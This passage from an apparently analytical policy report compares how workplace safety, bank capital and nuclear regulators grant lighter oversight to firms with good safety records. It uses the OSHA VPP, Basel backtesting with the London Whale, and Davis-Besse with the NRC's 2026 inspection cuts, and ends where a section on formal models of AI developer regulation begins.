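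OSHA accepted much of the criticism. In June 2009 the Department of Labor announced that OSHA would address the problems, and a memorandum from OSHA's acting head, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009), ordered regional offices to make changes. Staffing remained a problem. In ISHN's *Deputy assistant secretary testifies on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, an official blamed the program's rapid growth since 2003 for a backlog of evaluations. The automatic suspension and required meeting in the 2026 manual directly address the inaction GAO described, but they still leave the decision to the regional office, which is also responsible for promoting the program.

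### What an inspection prevents

OSHA's official reason for the exemption is that members' own protections "should make programmed inspections unnecessary". The best evidence on the effects of such inspections comes from California, where the state's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that had random inspections between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected.

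The inspections reduced injury claims by 9.4 percent and the cost of those claims by 26 percent. Levine, Toffel and Johnson found no detectable harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or company survival. Because workplaces were selected for inspection at random, the comparison avoids the main weakness of OSHA's figures for VPP members, which is that those workplaces chose to apply and had to qualify.

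Inspections may have a smaller effect at VPP sites, which already have safety systems and periodic evaluations, because an inspector might find less to fix. But the study may understate the loss from an exemption. Both groups in California knew that an inspector could come, so the study did not measure whether sites become less careful when they know that no routine visit will come.

Even so, exempting safer sites can make sense if OSHA sends the inspectors somewhere more dangerous. Suppose an inspection prevents 9.4 percent of injuries wherever it takes place. At a site with one injury a year, it would prevent about 0.09 injuries, and at a site with three, about 0.28. Moving the inspection to the more dangerous site would prevent about 0.19 more injuries a year, even if the prospect of an exemption made no one more careful.

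This argument depends on sites reporting injuries honestly. If the site that reports one injury actually has four and hides three, an inspection there would have prevented about 0.38 injuries a year, and moving that inspection to another site does more harm than good. It also removes a chance for an inspector to notice the injuries missing from the log.

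## Banking: lower capital requirements for risk models that predict losses well

Bank supervisors have far more outcomes to look at than most safety regulators, because a bank's trading desks make or lose money every working day, while a factory may go a year without a serious injury. Since the late 1990s, supervisors have used these trading results to help decide how much capital a bank must hold against its trading. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mostly shareholders' money. Banks generally prefer to hold less of it than supervisors would like.

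The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, proposed a standard formula for trading risks in 1993. Banks asked to use their own risk models instead, and the committee agreed in 1996. A bank's own model often produces a lower capital requirement than a formula because it can take fuller account of positions that offset one another. Permission to use one is therefore a kind of regulatory relief. Supervisors cannot easily tell a carefully built model from one that understates the bank's risks.

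### Counting exceptions

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out a test of banks' risk models. Each day the bank forecasts its value at risk, the loss it should exceed on only 1 percent of days. If the forecast is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, the supervisor counts an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year.

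The bank's required capital is its ten-day value at risk times a multiplier, which starts at 3 and rises with the number of exceptions. If the ten-day value at risk is $30 million, the bank needs $90 million in the green zone and $120 million in the red zone. The last two columns of the table give the chance of each result for an accurate model and for one whose forecast is too low on 2 percent of days.

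| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if true rate is 1% | Chance if true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

Banks count their exceptions every quarter, using the latest twelve months of data. In the yellow zone, the supervisor should normally raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for example by pointing to a sudden rise in market volatility that almost no model would have predicted. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, and the supervisor should also start an investigation. If a model has severe basic faults, the supervisor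 can consider forbidding the bank to use it.

### What 250 days can reveal

The chances in the table come from the binomial formula. If each day has the same probability p of an exception and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, p is 0.01, and the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions are 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 percent. They add up to 89.2 percent. With p at 0.02, the same five probabilities are 0.6, 3.3, 8.3, 14.0 and 17.7 percent, which add up to 43.9 percent. So a bank with twice as many exceptions as it should have still stays in the green zone in more than four years out of ten.

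These daily probabilities match those of the rare disaster in the earlier AI developer example, 0.01 with care and 0.02 without. In that example, relief had to be worth 300 to justify care that cost 3. If a bank could get an accurate model by spending 3 a year, and the supervisor granted relief to every bank in the green zone, relief of about 6.6 would be enough. The bank needs less relief only because the supervisor can count 250 results instead of one.

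A supervisor who finds 43.9 percent too high can lower the failure threshold or count exceptions over a longer period.

| Days counted | Exceptions needed to fail | Accurate models that fail | Models with a 2% rate that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% |
| 250 | 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% |
| 250 | 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 8.2% | 10.3% |

Failing every model with three or more exceptions would catch most of the bad ones, but it would also fail nearly half of the accurate ones. Counting exceptions over 1,000 trading days would reduce both errors, but it would take about four years, during which the bank may have replaced its model, its traders and most of its positions. A bank that fixed its model would also face higher capital requirements for longer because of old exceptions. The Basel Committee chose a year as a compromise between having many observations and testing regularly,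 and three zones because no single cut-off kept both errors low.

The test is better at catching larger errors. With the usual cut-off of five exceptions, a model with a true exception rate of 3 percent passes only 12.8 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 5 percent hardly ever passes. Many of the bad models that pass are therefore only moderately bad, at least on ordinary days.

### What a bank gains by understating its risks

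The Basel Committee set the increases in the multiplier to roughly offset the forecast's shortfall. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a true rate of 2 percent. If daily results follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, an accurate forecast would be about 1.14 times as large as one with that rate, so the multiplier of 3 would need to rise to about 3.4 (3 × 1.14).

A bank that deliberately keeps its loss forecasts low saves capital every day, but it faces the higher multiplier only if it has enough exceptions. Because the bank might escape the increase, one that only offsets the low forecasts is too small to deter it. The next table shows the average result, assuming that daily results are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and that the supervisor only applies the standard increases. Forecasts and capital are shown as percentages of an accurate bank's.

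| True exception rate | Forecast | Average multiplier | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 111 | 3.00 | 109 |
| 1% | 100 | 3.05 | 100 |
| 2% | 88 | 3.32 | 96 |
| 3% | 81 | 3.63 | 96 |
| 5% | 71 | 3.94 | 91 |

A bank that understates its risks gains slightly on average. The gain is large if it understates them severely, because the multiplier can't go above 4. If a bank halved its forecasts, its losses would exceed them on about 12 percent of days, and it would probably reach the red zone within four or five months. It would still need a third less capital than an honest bank. The cap on the multiplier weakens the penalty, just as limited liability does.

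The main deterrent has to be the supervisor's power to investigate and to forbid the model. A bank that fears this, or just dislikes explaining exceptions, may overstate its risk instead. In the table, a bank whose true exception rate is 0.5 percent holds 9 percent more capital than it needs to, but its chance of leaving the green zone in a given year falls from 10.8 percent to about 1 percent. The supervisor would see an excellent record from an inaccurate model, though this error protects the public.

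### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The trades became known as the London Whale trades because the positions were so large. According to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, the bank changed its value-at-risk model while the losses were building up.

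Demos, a think tank that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that JPMorgan rushed the new model into use in January 2012, as the losses became apparent, because it showed less risk in the portfolio. It says good practice would have been to run the old and new models together for several months to look for anomalies, but the bank did not. The traders then added to their positions.

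A Senate subcommittee led the main official inquiry, and its staff published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The trade publication Risk.net covered the findings in *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, which reported that efforts to free up the traders and reduce the capital the bank needed centered on measures of trading capital. This is the incentive in the table above, because a new model that forecasts lower losses reduces the requirement immediately, while any exceptions it causes take months to accumulate.

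The inquiry also found problems that counting exceptions could not have solved. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that investigators found the bank had ignored its own risk limits and tried to hide the losses from regulators and the public. A backtest compares forecasts with the profits and losses that a bank records, so traders can remove an exception by valuing their positions too generously, just as an employer can remove an injury from a log. However, a trading loss usually has to be recorded when the bank sells the position or the contract ends.

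The investigators criticized the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervised the bank, for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly. The case shows that supervisors need to examine why a bank is changing its model when the change happens, instead of waiting for a year of results from the new one. Because it is only one case, it can't show how often banks choose models to save capital.

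### Ordinary days and crises

Even an honest bank with an accurate forecast can pass the test and be in great danger, because the test counts losses above the forecast but ignores their size. Value at risk marks where the worst 1 percent of days begins and doesn't measure how bad those days are. Two banks with forecasts of $10 million can each have two exceptions in a year and stay in the green zone, even if one loses $11 million each time and the other loses $500 million. The Basel Committee tells supervisors to worry more about losses far above the forecast, but the standard increases in capital requirements depend only on the number of exceptions.

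A trading desk that sells insurance against market crashes earns a small premium on most days and suffers an enormous loss about once in ten years, or once in 2,500 trading days. The forecast has to cover only 99 percent of days, so it doesn't have to cover a loss this rare, and any given year has a 90 percent chance of passing without one. A crash counts as a single exception, so the desk could lose more than the bank's entire capital and the bank would still be in the green zone.

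Crises also break the assumption that days are independent. In a calm year, a bank collects 250 daily observations that may contain almost no information about how its model would perform in a panic. When conditions change, many exceptions can occur within weeks for the same reason. The Basel Committee calls this a regime shift and treats it as a possible excuse for ten exceptions, since the model may only need an update. That is fair to the bank, but it makes the test hardest to interpret when losses are greatest.

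The capital requirement depends on a ten-day forecast, but the supervisor tests one-day forecasts because a bank's positions can change a lot in ten days. Even one-day results may include income from other sources, such as fees. If a bank loses $11 million on its positions and earns $2 million in fees, its net loss is $9 million, and a forecast that losses would not exceed $10 million appears correct. The Basel Committee therefore urges banks to run a second test against the profit or loss they would have made if they had kept the previous evening's positions and done nothing else.

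An AI regulator could get the same kind of evidence by counting how often a developer's filters fail on everyday requests. With thousands of requests, it could measure the filters well. But it would learn much less about a catastrophe with a different cause, however many requests it counted.

### Why supervisors kept the test

The Basel Committee knew about many of these weaknesses in 1996. It argued that a clear framework, "though limited and imperfect", was better than relying purely on supervisors' judgment or giving banks no incentive. Many banks and other commenters on the proposal had wanted strong incentives to keep improving models. An outcome test also lets supervisors check results in a system that otherwise relies heavily on banks to calculate their own risks.

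Supervisors were meant to review how a bank managed risk as well as count its exceptions. Under the 1996 rules, a bank that used its own model also had to meet strict risk management standards, and supervisors could consider its compliance when deciding how to respond to a yellow-zone result. The Basel Committee asked banks to document and explain each exception. An exception might result from a computer dividing by the wrong number, missing positions from a foreign office, or bad luck. Testing each trading unit separately can help trace a problem to its source.

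The yellow zone is useful in large part because it helps supervisors decide which banks to investigate. About 11 percent of accurate models produce five or more exceptions in a year, compared with 56 percent of models whose true exception rate is 2 percent. Investigating only the banks with five or more exceptions saves supervisors a lot of work and still finds more than half of the bad models each year. Holmström's suggestion of investigating after a bad result works here because bad results are common enough to trigger investigations before a disaster. It works only for faults that show up on ordinary days, so supervisors still have to check for other faults directly.

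### The rules since the financial crisis

Banks held too little capital against trading losses in the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee responded in 2016 with new standards, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, and revised them in 2019. The standards base capital on expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, instead of the loss at which the worst cases begin. This partly addresses the problem of size, but a bank still has to estimate losses it may never have experienced.

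The tests also became more detailed. The Basel Committee now requires each trading desk to pass its own backtest and a profit and loss attribution test before it can use a model. The attribution test checks whether the risk model accounts for the gains and losses that the bank's own pricing systems produce. Banks run both tests every quarter. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* also requires a backtest of the whole bank. Testing by desk makes it harder for good results elsewhere to mask a bad model, and when a desk fails, the bank loses its relief only for that desk.

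Countries have been slow to adopt these standards, which they originally agreed to apply from January 2022. Canada and Japan have adopted them. The European Union has postponed them twice and now plans to apply them from January 2027. Britain expects to apply the new standard formula in 2027 and the rules for banks' own models in 2028.

American regulators abandoned a 2023 proposal after a backlash and published another in March 2026, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). The new proposal would affect America's eight "global systemically important" banks, whose failure could damage the world financial system. If they used the standard formula for everything, it would raise their trading capital by about 89 percent,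 estimates the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a derivatives trade body (*Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update*, 2026). The association's members would benefit from lower requirements, but if the estimate is even roughly right, permission to use a model could be worth a great deal.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes worldwide adoption of the new models as very limited, and attributes part of the difficulty to strict requirements for market data. It also reports that several trading desks have had trouble passing the attribution test for reasons that may be unrelated to faults in their models. A test that fails too many sound models can discourage good banks from seeking relief. Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*, reports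 that market risk experts think small differences in the American rules add up to a stronger incentive to use models.

The regulation, which the European Commission adopted in June, would make the attribution test a monitoring tool for three years, so failing it would not directly raise a bank's capital requirement. The changes would apply from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objected, according to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. Some details of the EU's reforms are still unsettled. On 3 December, Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission was likely to drop a discount for the standard formula.

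The June regulation also contains an optional multiplier for banks whose capital requirements would otherwise rise under the new standards. It is meant to protect European banks from competitors in countries with looser or later rules. Under the 1996 multiplier, a bank's capital requirement depended on how well its forecasts had performed. The new multiplier sets relief according to how much more capital the new standards would require, so a bank can qualify without forecasting well.

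## Nuclear power: lighter inspection when the feared accident is rare

The accident nuclear regulators fear most, the melting of a reactor's core, is so rare that they have almost no outcomes to count, whereas bank supervisors have 250 trading results a year. Suppose the annual chance of a core accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor if operators take care and 2 in 10,000 if they don't. A hundred reactors would then have a 78 percent chance of running for 25 years without a core accident if their operators were careful, and a 61 percent chance if they weren't. Even 25 years without a core accident across the whole industry would therefore be weak evidence of care, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades plants on smaller and more common events.

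### How the NRC grades plants

The NRC adopted its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000 and uses it to rate each reactor every three months. Plants compile and report their own performance indicators, such as unplanned power changes, failures of important safety equipment and leaks of cooling water. The NRC checks these figures, and its inspectors add what they find on site. *Reactor Performance* (2024), a review by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, counts nearly two dozen indicators.

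Indicators and findings fall into seven areas that the NRC calls cornerstones. These include preventing events that could start an accident, keeping safety systems ready, and maintaining the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The NRC gives each result a color. A green finding has very low safety significance, a white one low to moderate, a yellow one substantial and a red one high. The NRC uses the colors to place the reactor in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix.

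| Column | The NRC's name for it | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee response | Baseline inspection only |
| 2 | Regulatory response | More scrutiny from the regional office |
| 3 | Degraded performance | More scrutiny from the regional office |
| 4 | Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Attention from headquarters |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Attention from headquarters |

This resembles Harrington's light and heavy groups, but nuclear plants in the light group get far more attention than a compliant factory or a VPP site. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, puts baseline inspection at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors, before his proposed cuts. The NRC also bases at least two inspectors permanently at every plant.

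The older system rated plants only about once every two years, and many people considered it subjective. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Reactor Oversight Process*, argues that quarterly ratings reveal a decline sooner and that the Action Matrix requires the NRC to respond, whereas low scores used to lead to little more than observation.

### What a smaller event must share with a disaster

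Small events can stand in for a core accident as a measure of safety effort only if the same care prevents both. Suppose a careless plant averages two unplanned shutdowns a year and a careful one averages one. Over three years, the careful plant has an 82 percent chance of four or fewer shutdowns, compared with 29 percent for the careless plant. The shutdown record is therefore a better test than the audit in the example at the start of the report.

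A plant that takes care over everything that causes shutdowns but neglects slow corrosion would also have an 82 percent chance of passing, so the record would not reveal the neglect that might cause a disaster. Relief tied to the record could even make things worse, because a plant that halts its reactor at short notice to look for a leak may add an unplanned power change to its record that it would have avoided by continuing to run.

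Near misses, in which most of a plant's defenses fail and only luck or one last barrier prevents an accident, share more causes with disasters than routine shutdowns do. The NRC tracks a similar category, accident sequence precursors, which are equipment failures and other events that raise the risk of core damage past a set level. But near misses are less common than shutdowns and often much harder to notice, because a shutdown stops electricity production while a corroding reactor can run normally for years.

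### Davis-Besse: green on every measure

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel while repairing cracked nozzles there. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes the discovery as chance. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the pressurized water, and it was never designed to do so.

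If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the vessel could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The corrosion had been spreading for at least four years. During that time the NRC consistently regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, and it gave Davis-Besse only green grades from the time color grading began in April 2000.

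One of the indicators measured leaks of cooling water, which was corroding the lid. The NRC allowed leaks of up to 1 gallon per minute from unidentified sources. Davis-Besse had usually leaked 0.06 gallons per minute or less. After repairs in 1999 it leaked between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times its old level but no more than a quarter of the limit. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of the limit.

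The limit dated from 1973 and was based on what plants could then measure, not on how much leakage could damage steel. The NRC would have learned more by comparing the leak with the plant's own history, but a color grade based on a fixed limit leaves out that information.

FirstEnergy also had to clean acid deposits off the reactor building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Filters that normally lasted a month clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust. The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew about these problems but did not realize what they could mean. After the new process began in 2000, inspectors no longer mentioned the leaks in their reports, because the process limited reports to issues of more than minor significance.

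Davis-Besse's good record made it harder for the NRC to discover the plant's true condition. The regional office was short of staff and sent people to plants with known problems. At its assessment meetings, staff spent much less time discussing plants that performed well. When inspectors noticed something odd at Davis-Besse, they tended to assume that FirstEnergy would fix it. Because the NRC asked fewer questions, it found fewer problems, which reinforced the plant's good reputation.

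### What the operator knew, and why the inspection was late

FirstEnergy had better information than the NRC and used it badly. For more than a decade it had put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. In 2000 it restarted the reactor before workers had removed all the acid deposits from the lid, although its work orders and later reports indicated that the cleaning was complete.

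In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown at its Davis-Besse plant, planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff concluded in September that Davis-Besse failed four of the agency's five safety principles, and they drafted an order to shut it down. The agency then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

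NRC officials believed they needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but they couldn't get proof without shutting the reactor down. GAO found that the agency had no specific guidance for such decisions and had barely documented this one. The NRC underestimated the accident risk, and even its estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted.

CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002) reported that the NRC's Inspector General, an independent watchdog inside the agency, concluded that officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown. According to the trade magazine ENR, the Inspector General believed staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances. The commissioners rejected most of this. *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve 2003), a reply from the agency's chairman, accepts one of the five findings in part and calls the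 others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the NRC that the plant could safely run into 2002. Prosecutors charged three people and won convictions against two, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014).

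The company's finances help explain its behavior. GAO's figures imply that replacement electricity cost FirstEnergy about $550,000 a day during a routine refueling shutdown, while the NRC's largest fine was $120,000 per violation per day. But the two-year shutdown after the discovery cost the company about $640 million, far more than it could have saved by waiting. An outcome penalty of that size would have made the company careful only if its managers had foreseen the danger, and they may have thought such severe corrosion very unlikely.

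### What the NRC changed

An NRC task force concluded that the damage had been preventable. It blamed the plant for neglecting safety problems, the NRC for failing to use information it already had, and the plant, the NRC, and the rest of the industry for not learning from earlier leaks elsewhere. Senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

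Most of the changes improved process evidence. The NRC ordered closer examination of vessel lids, trained inspectors to recognize acid corrosion, and set up a system for collecting reports of problems from plants around the world. Its inspectors began to look for signs of a weak safety culture, meaning an organization that does not put safety first. The agency also began auditing a sample of plants' promises every three years to see whether they had been kept. When Davis-Besse restarted in March 2004, FirstEnergy had to pay for annual outside assessments of the plant for five years.

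GAO wanted the NRC to go further and develop a way to spot early changes in how operators approach safety. The NRC objected that this would involve it in managing the plants. GAO replied that the NRC could study such changes without telling operators how to run their plants.

In 2010, an inspection that the NRC had required found new cracks in Davis-Besse's nozzles before they could cause similar damage. One case is not much evidence, but the inspection did detect the kind of problem that had been present in 2002 despite the plant's green record.

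### Fewer inspections for the whole industry

In March 2026 the NRC voted to lighten inspections at every plant at once. Together with other recent changes, the vote will reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. That total includes security inspections, which will use about half their previous resources under the plan in NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*.

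The agency justifies the cut mainly by the industry's record. King reports that the annual number of accident precursors has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, called scrams, have run at about half their early rate since 2020, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of findings worse than green was about 70 percent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, and the number of indicators worse than green was 86 percent lower. Congress had also told the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and President Trump had ordered it to cut unnecessary burdens.

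These trends are much better evidence than 25 years without a meltdown, because they rest on many events and a fall of half or more across the industry is too large to be luck. They are weaker evidence about hidden effort, because King attributes much of the fall in serious findings to new equipment that makes any single failure less dangerous, and some of it to changes in how the NRC grades security problems. Better equipment is a good reason to inspect less, since it stays in place when nobody is watching, while careful maintenance may not continue.

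Relief for the whole nuclear industry gives each plant little reason to be careful, and federal preemption of state AI laws has the same problem. But the Action Matrix still distinguishes between plants, so each still has an incentive to avoid the worse columns.

Some of the cuts affect the kind of evidence that the NRC lacked at Davis-Besse. Inspectors will spend fewer hours reviewing acid corrosion and record fewer findings of very low significance. The NRC is dropping its separate procedure for verifying the indicators that plants report, and moving the important parts into other inspections. King points out that these checks rarely uncovered violations or changed a plant's column. That might mean the checks were unnecessary, or that plants reported accurately because they expected someone to check.

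The commissioners cut engineering inspections by more than their staff had proposed. These inspections had averaged 280 hours a year at each site. The staff recommended 175 hours every year, but the commissioners chose 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year.

*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memorandum that records the vote, allows the staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Even with fewer inspectors, the staff would easily notice a rise in scrams, but they could miss another slow leak.

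### How much a firm should lose after a large accident

The NRC can respond to an accident as well as to warning signs, and economists have worked out how severe the response should be. *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008; final version 2010) models a firm whose hidden effort makes large, rare losses less frequent. Its examples include industrial hazards, medical errors and bad bank loans.

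A principal lets the firm run a risky operation of size X. Accidents happen at random, averaging λ a year if the firm takes care and λ + Δλ if it doesn't. The principal bears the cost of each accident, which is proportional to X. The firm gains B a year per unit of size by cutting corners. It can't be made to pay for accidents, but it can lose future income. The firm's prospects, W, are the present value of all it expects to receive from the principal.

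Over a short time dt, cutting corners gains the firm BX dt and raises the chance of an accident by Δλ dt. If an accident lowers the firm's prospects by H, taking care is worthwhile when

H ≥ bX, where b = B / Δλ.

The condition is the same as in the one-period model, except that the firm loses prospects instead of relief. Every accident must reduce the firm's prospects by at least bX, because a smaller loss would make cutting corners profitable. The best contract sets the loss at exactly bX, so the firm bears no more risk from bad luck than necessary.

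The firm must also have enough left to lose after an accident. If its remaining prospects were worth less than b per unit of size, it would have no reason to prevent the next accident. The principal then has to shrink the operation, which reduces what the firm can gain by neglecting safety. The new size is (W − bX) / b, where W is the value of the firm's prospects before the accident and X is its old size. Shrinking wastes profitable capacity, so the principal does it only when W was below 2b per unit of size.

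Suppose a full-size firm saves 1 a year by cutting corners, and care lowers the accident rate from 0.2 to 0.1 a year. Then b is 1 / 0.1 = 10. Between accidents, the firm's prospects grow by ρW + λbX a year, where ρ is its discount rate. With ρ at 5 percent, a full-size firm gains 5 percent of W plus 1, and the extra 1 offsets the average yearly loss from accidents. This firm has bad luck:

| Year | Event | Prospects before | Prospects after | Size after |
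|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First accident | 22.0 | 12.0 | 100% |
| 3 | Second accident | 17.2 | 7.2 | 72% |
| 4 | Third accident | 8.3 | 1.1 | 11% |

The first accident does not shrink the firm, because its prospects still exceed 10. The second leaves its prospects at 7.2, enough to support 72 percent of its former size. The third comes before the firm has had time to recover, and almost closes it. Without that third accident, the firm would have needed nearly six years to recover enough to have another accident without shrinking.

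Growth has the opposite effect, because a larger firm has more to gain by cutting corners and the same prospects must cover a larger operation. Unless expansion is very cheap, the principal allows it only when prospects per unit of size have reached a threshold. If the threshold were 25, the firm in the table would have to go about eight years without another accident after its second before it could grow. If firms can grow only slowly, even one that always takes care eventually shrinks to nothing through repeated downsizing.

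### What the model asks of a regulator

The principal in this model must be willing to shrink the firm after an accident, or the firm would have no reason to take care. But because the firm always takes care under the contract, the principal knows that every accident is bad luck. Shrinking the firm then destroys value without punishing any fault, so the principal is tempted to be lenient. Regulators face the same temptation when a shutdown would be expensive. If the Inspector General was right about Davis-Besse, NRC staff gave in to that temptation before they knew how bad the damage was.

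The principal must also see every accident, and everyone must survive it. A firm that can hide an accident avoids losing its prospects. A core accident could bankrupt the operator or do so much harm that punishing the operator afterward would hardly matter.

Withdrawing relief is a weak penalty for accidents that rare. In the rare-disaster example, a developer takes care only if it stands to lose at least 300 from a disaster. If full regulation costs it 20 a year and it discounts the future at 5 percent, the regulator would have to withdraw relief for about 28 years to impose that loss. For much of that time the developer would have little relief left to lose, so a second disaster would cost it much less than the first.

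Near misses make the problem easier to manage because a regulator can see them and a firm can survive them. If they are ten times as common as disasters, and care prevents the same share of both, a penalty of 30 for each near miss is enough, equal to about a year and a half without relief. But if the regulator learns of only one near miss in three, the penalty has to rise to 90, or about five years. Fewer inspections therefore require harsher penalties, which give firms more reason to hide what inspectors miss. Davis-Besse's two-year shutdown was a heavy penalty for a near miss, but the plant had gone at least four years without anyone noticing the problem.

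Biais and colleagues also describe their contract as insurance. The firm pays the first part of each loss from its cash reserves, and an insurer pays the rest. The premium falls while there are no accidents and rises sharply after one. If the firm's reserves run low, it must shrink.

### The industry's own inspectors

American nuclear plants have an insurer that charges safer plants less. It uses inspections to judge safety because losses are too rare to reveal much about any one plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which power companies set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, carries out the inspections. Another such accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran theirs.

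INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people at work and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO tells the company's executives the grade but does not publish it. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the power companies, considers the grades when it sets premiums.

A mutual insurer's customers pay for one another's losses, which gives them a reason to want strict inspections. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurers can reduce harm most effectively where accidents are catastrophic and the market does little to discourage them. Trout recommends a specialized insurer for AI developers, ideally a mutual. The nuclear mutual's policies cover damage to the plants and the cost of long outages. A separate system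 covers harm to the neighbors, and federal law caps the industry's liability to them. So even a premium that perfectly matched a plant's risk to its owners would leave out much of its risk to everyone else.

Keeping the grades confidential probably makes plants more open with INPO, because managers can admit a weakness to engineers from another company without seeing it in the newspaper or in a lawsuit. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from testing whether plants with good grades have fewer accidents or near misses.

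It is hard to tell how well INPO works. The industry's record has improved greatly, but the NRC's oversight and the plants' equipment also changed. There is no comparison group, because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a paper from the industry's lobbying group, includes an index of plant performance that INPO compiles. Like the NRC's indicators, such an index can improve while a problem it doesn't measure gets worse.

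Two cases suggest that peer review alone is not enough. In 1987, eight years after INPO began, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control room staff had been sleeping on duty. At Davis-Besse, the corrosion spread for years while both INPO and the NRC oversaw the plant. The NRC's task force attributed the damage partly to the industry's failure to follow up on lessons from other plants, and sharing such lessons is one of INPO's main jobs.

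The NRC aims to assess the effects of the 2026 changes by December 2028, and will then review its cooperation agreement with INPO. If the NRC relies more on INPO as its own inspectors do less, the case for keeping oversight light will rest partly on INPO grades that the public can't see.

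## Formal models of AI developers who may cut corners

No government has tied regulatory relief for AI developers to safety outcomes for long enough to show what happens, whereas researchers have decades of records on factories, banks and reactors. Most of the evidence on AI so far comes from theoretical models, which economists and computer scientists have built to work out how developers, regulators and auditors would each respond to a given rule.

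The models differ most in what the regulator can't see. In one, the regulator can't see how risky the developer thinks its system is, and in another, how well the system performs. In two models of AI supply chains, the regulator can see everything important. A 2023 model of private regulators is the only one in which a developer can neglect safety and possibly go undetected, which is the central problem for relief tied to safety outcomes.

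### Charging developers for the harm they do

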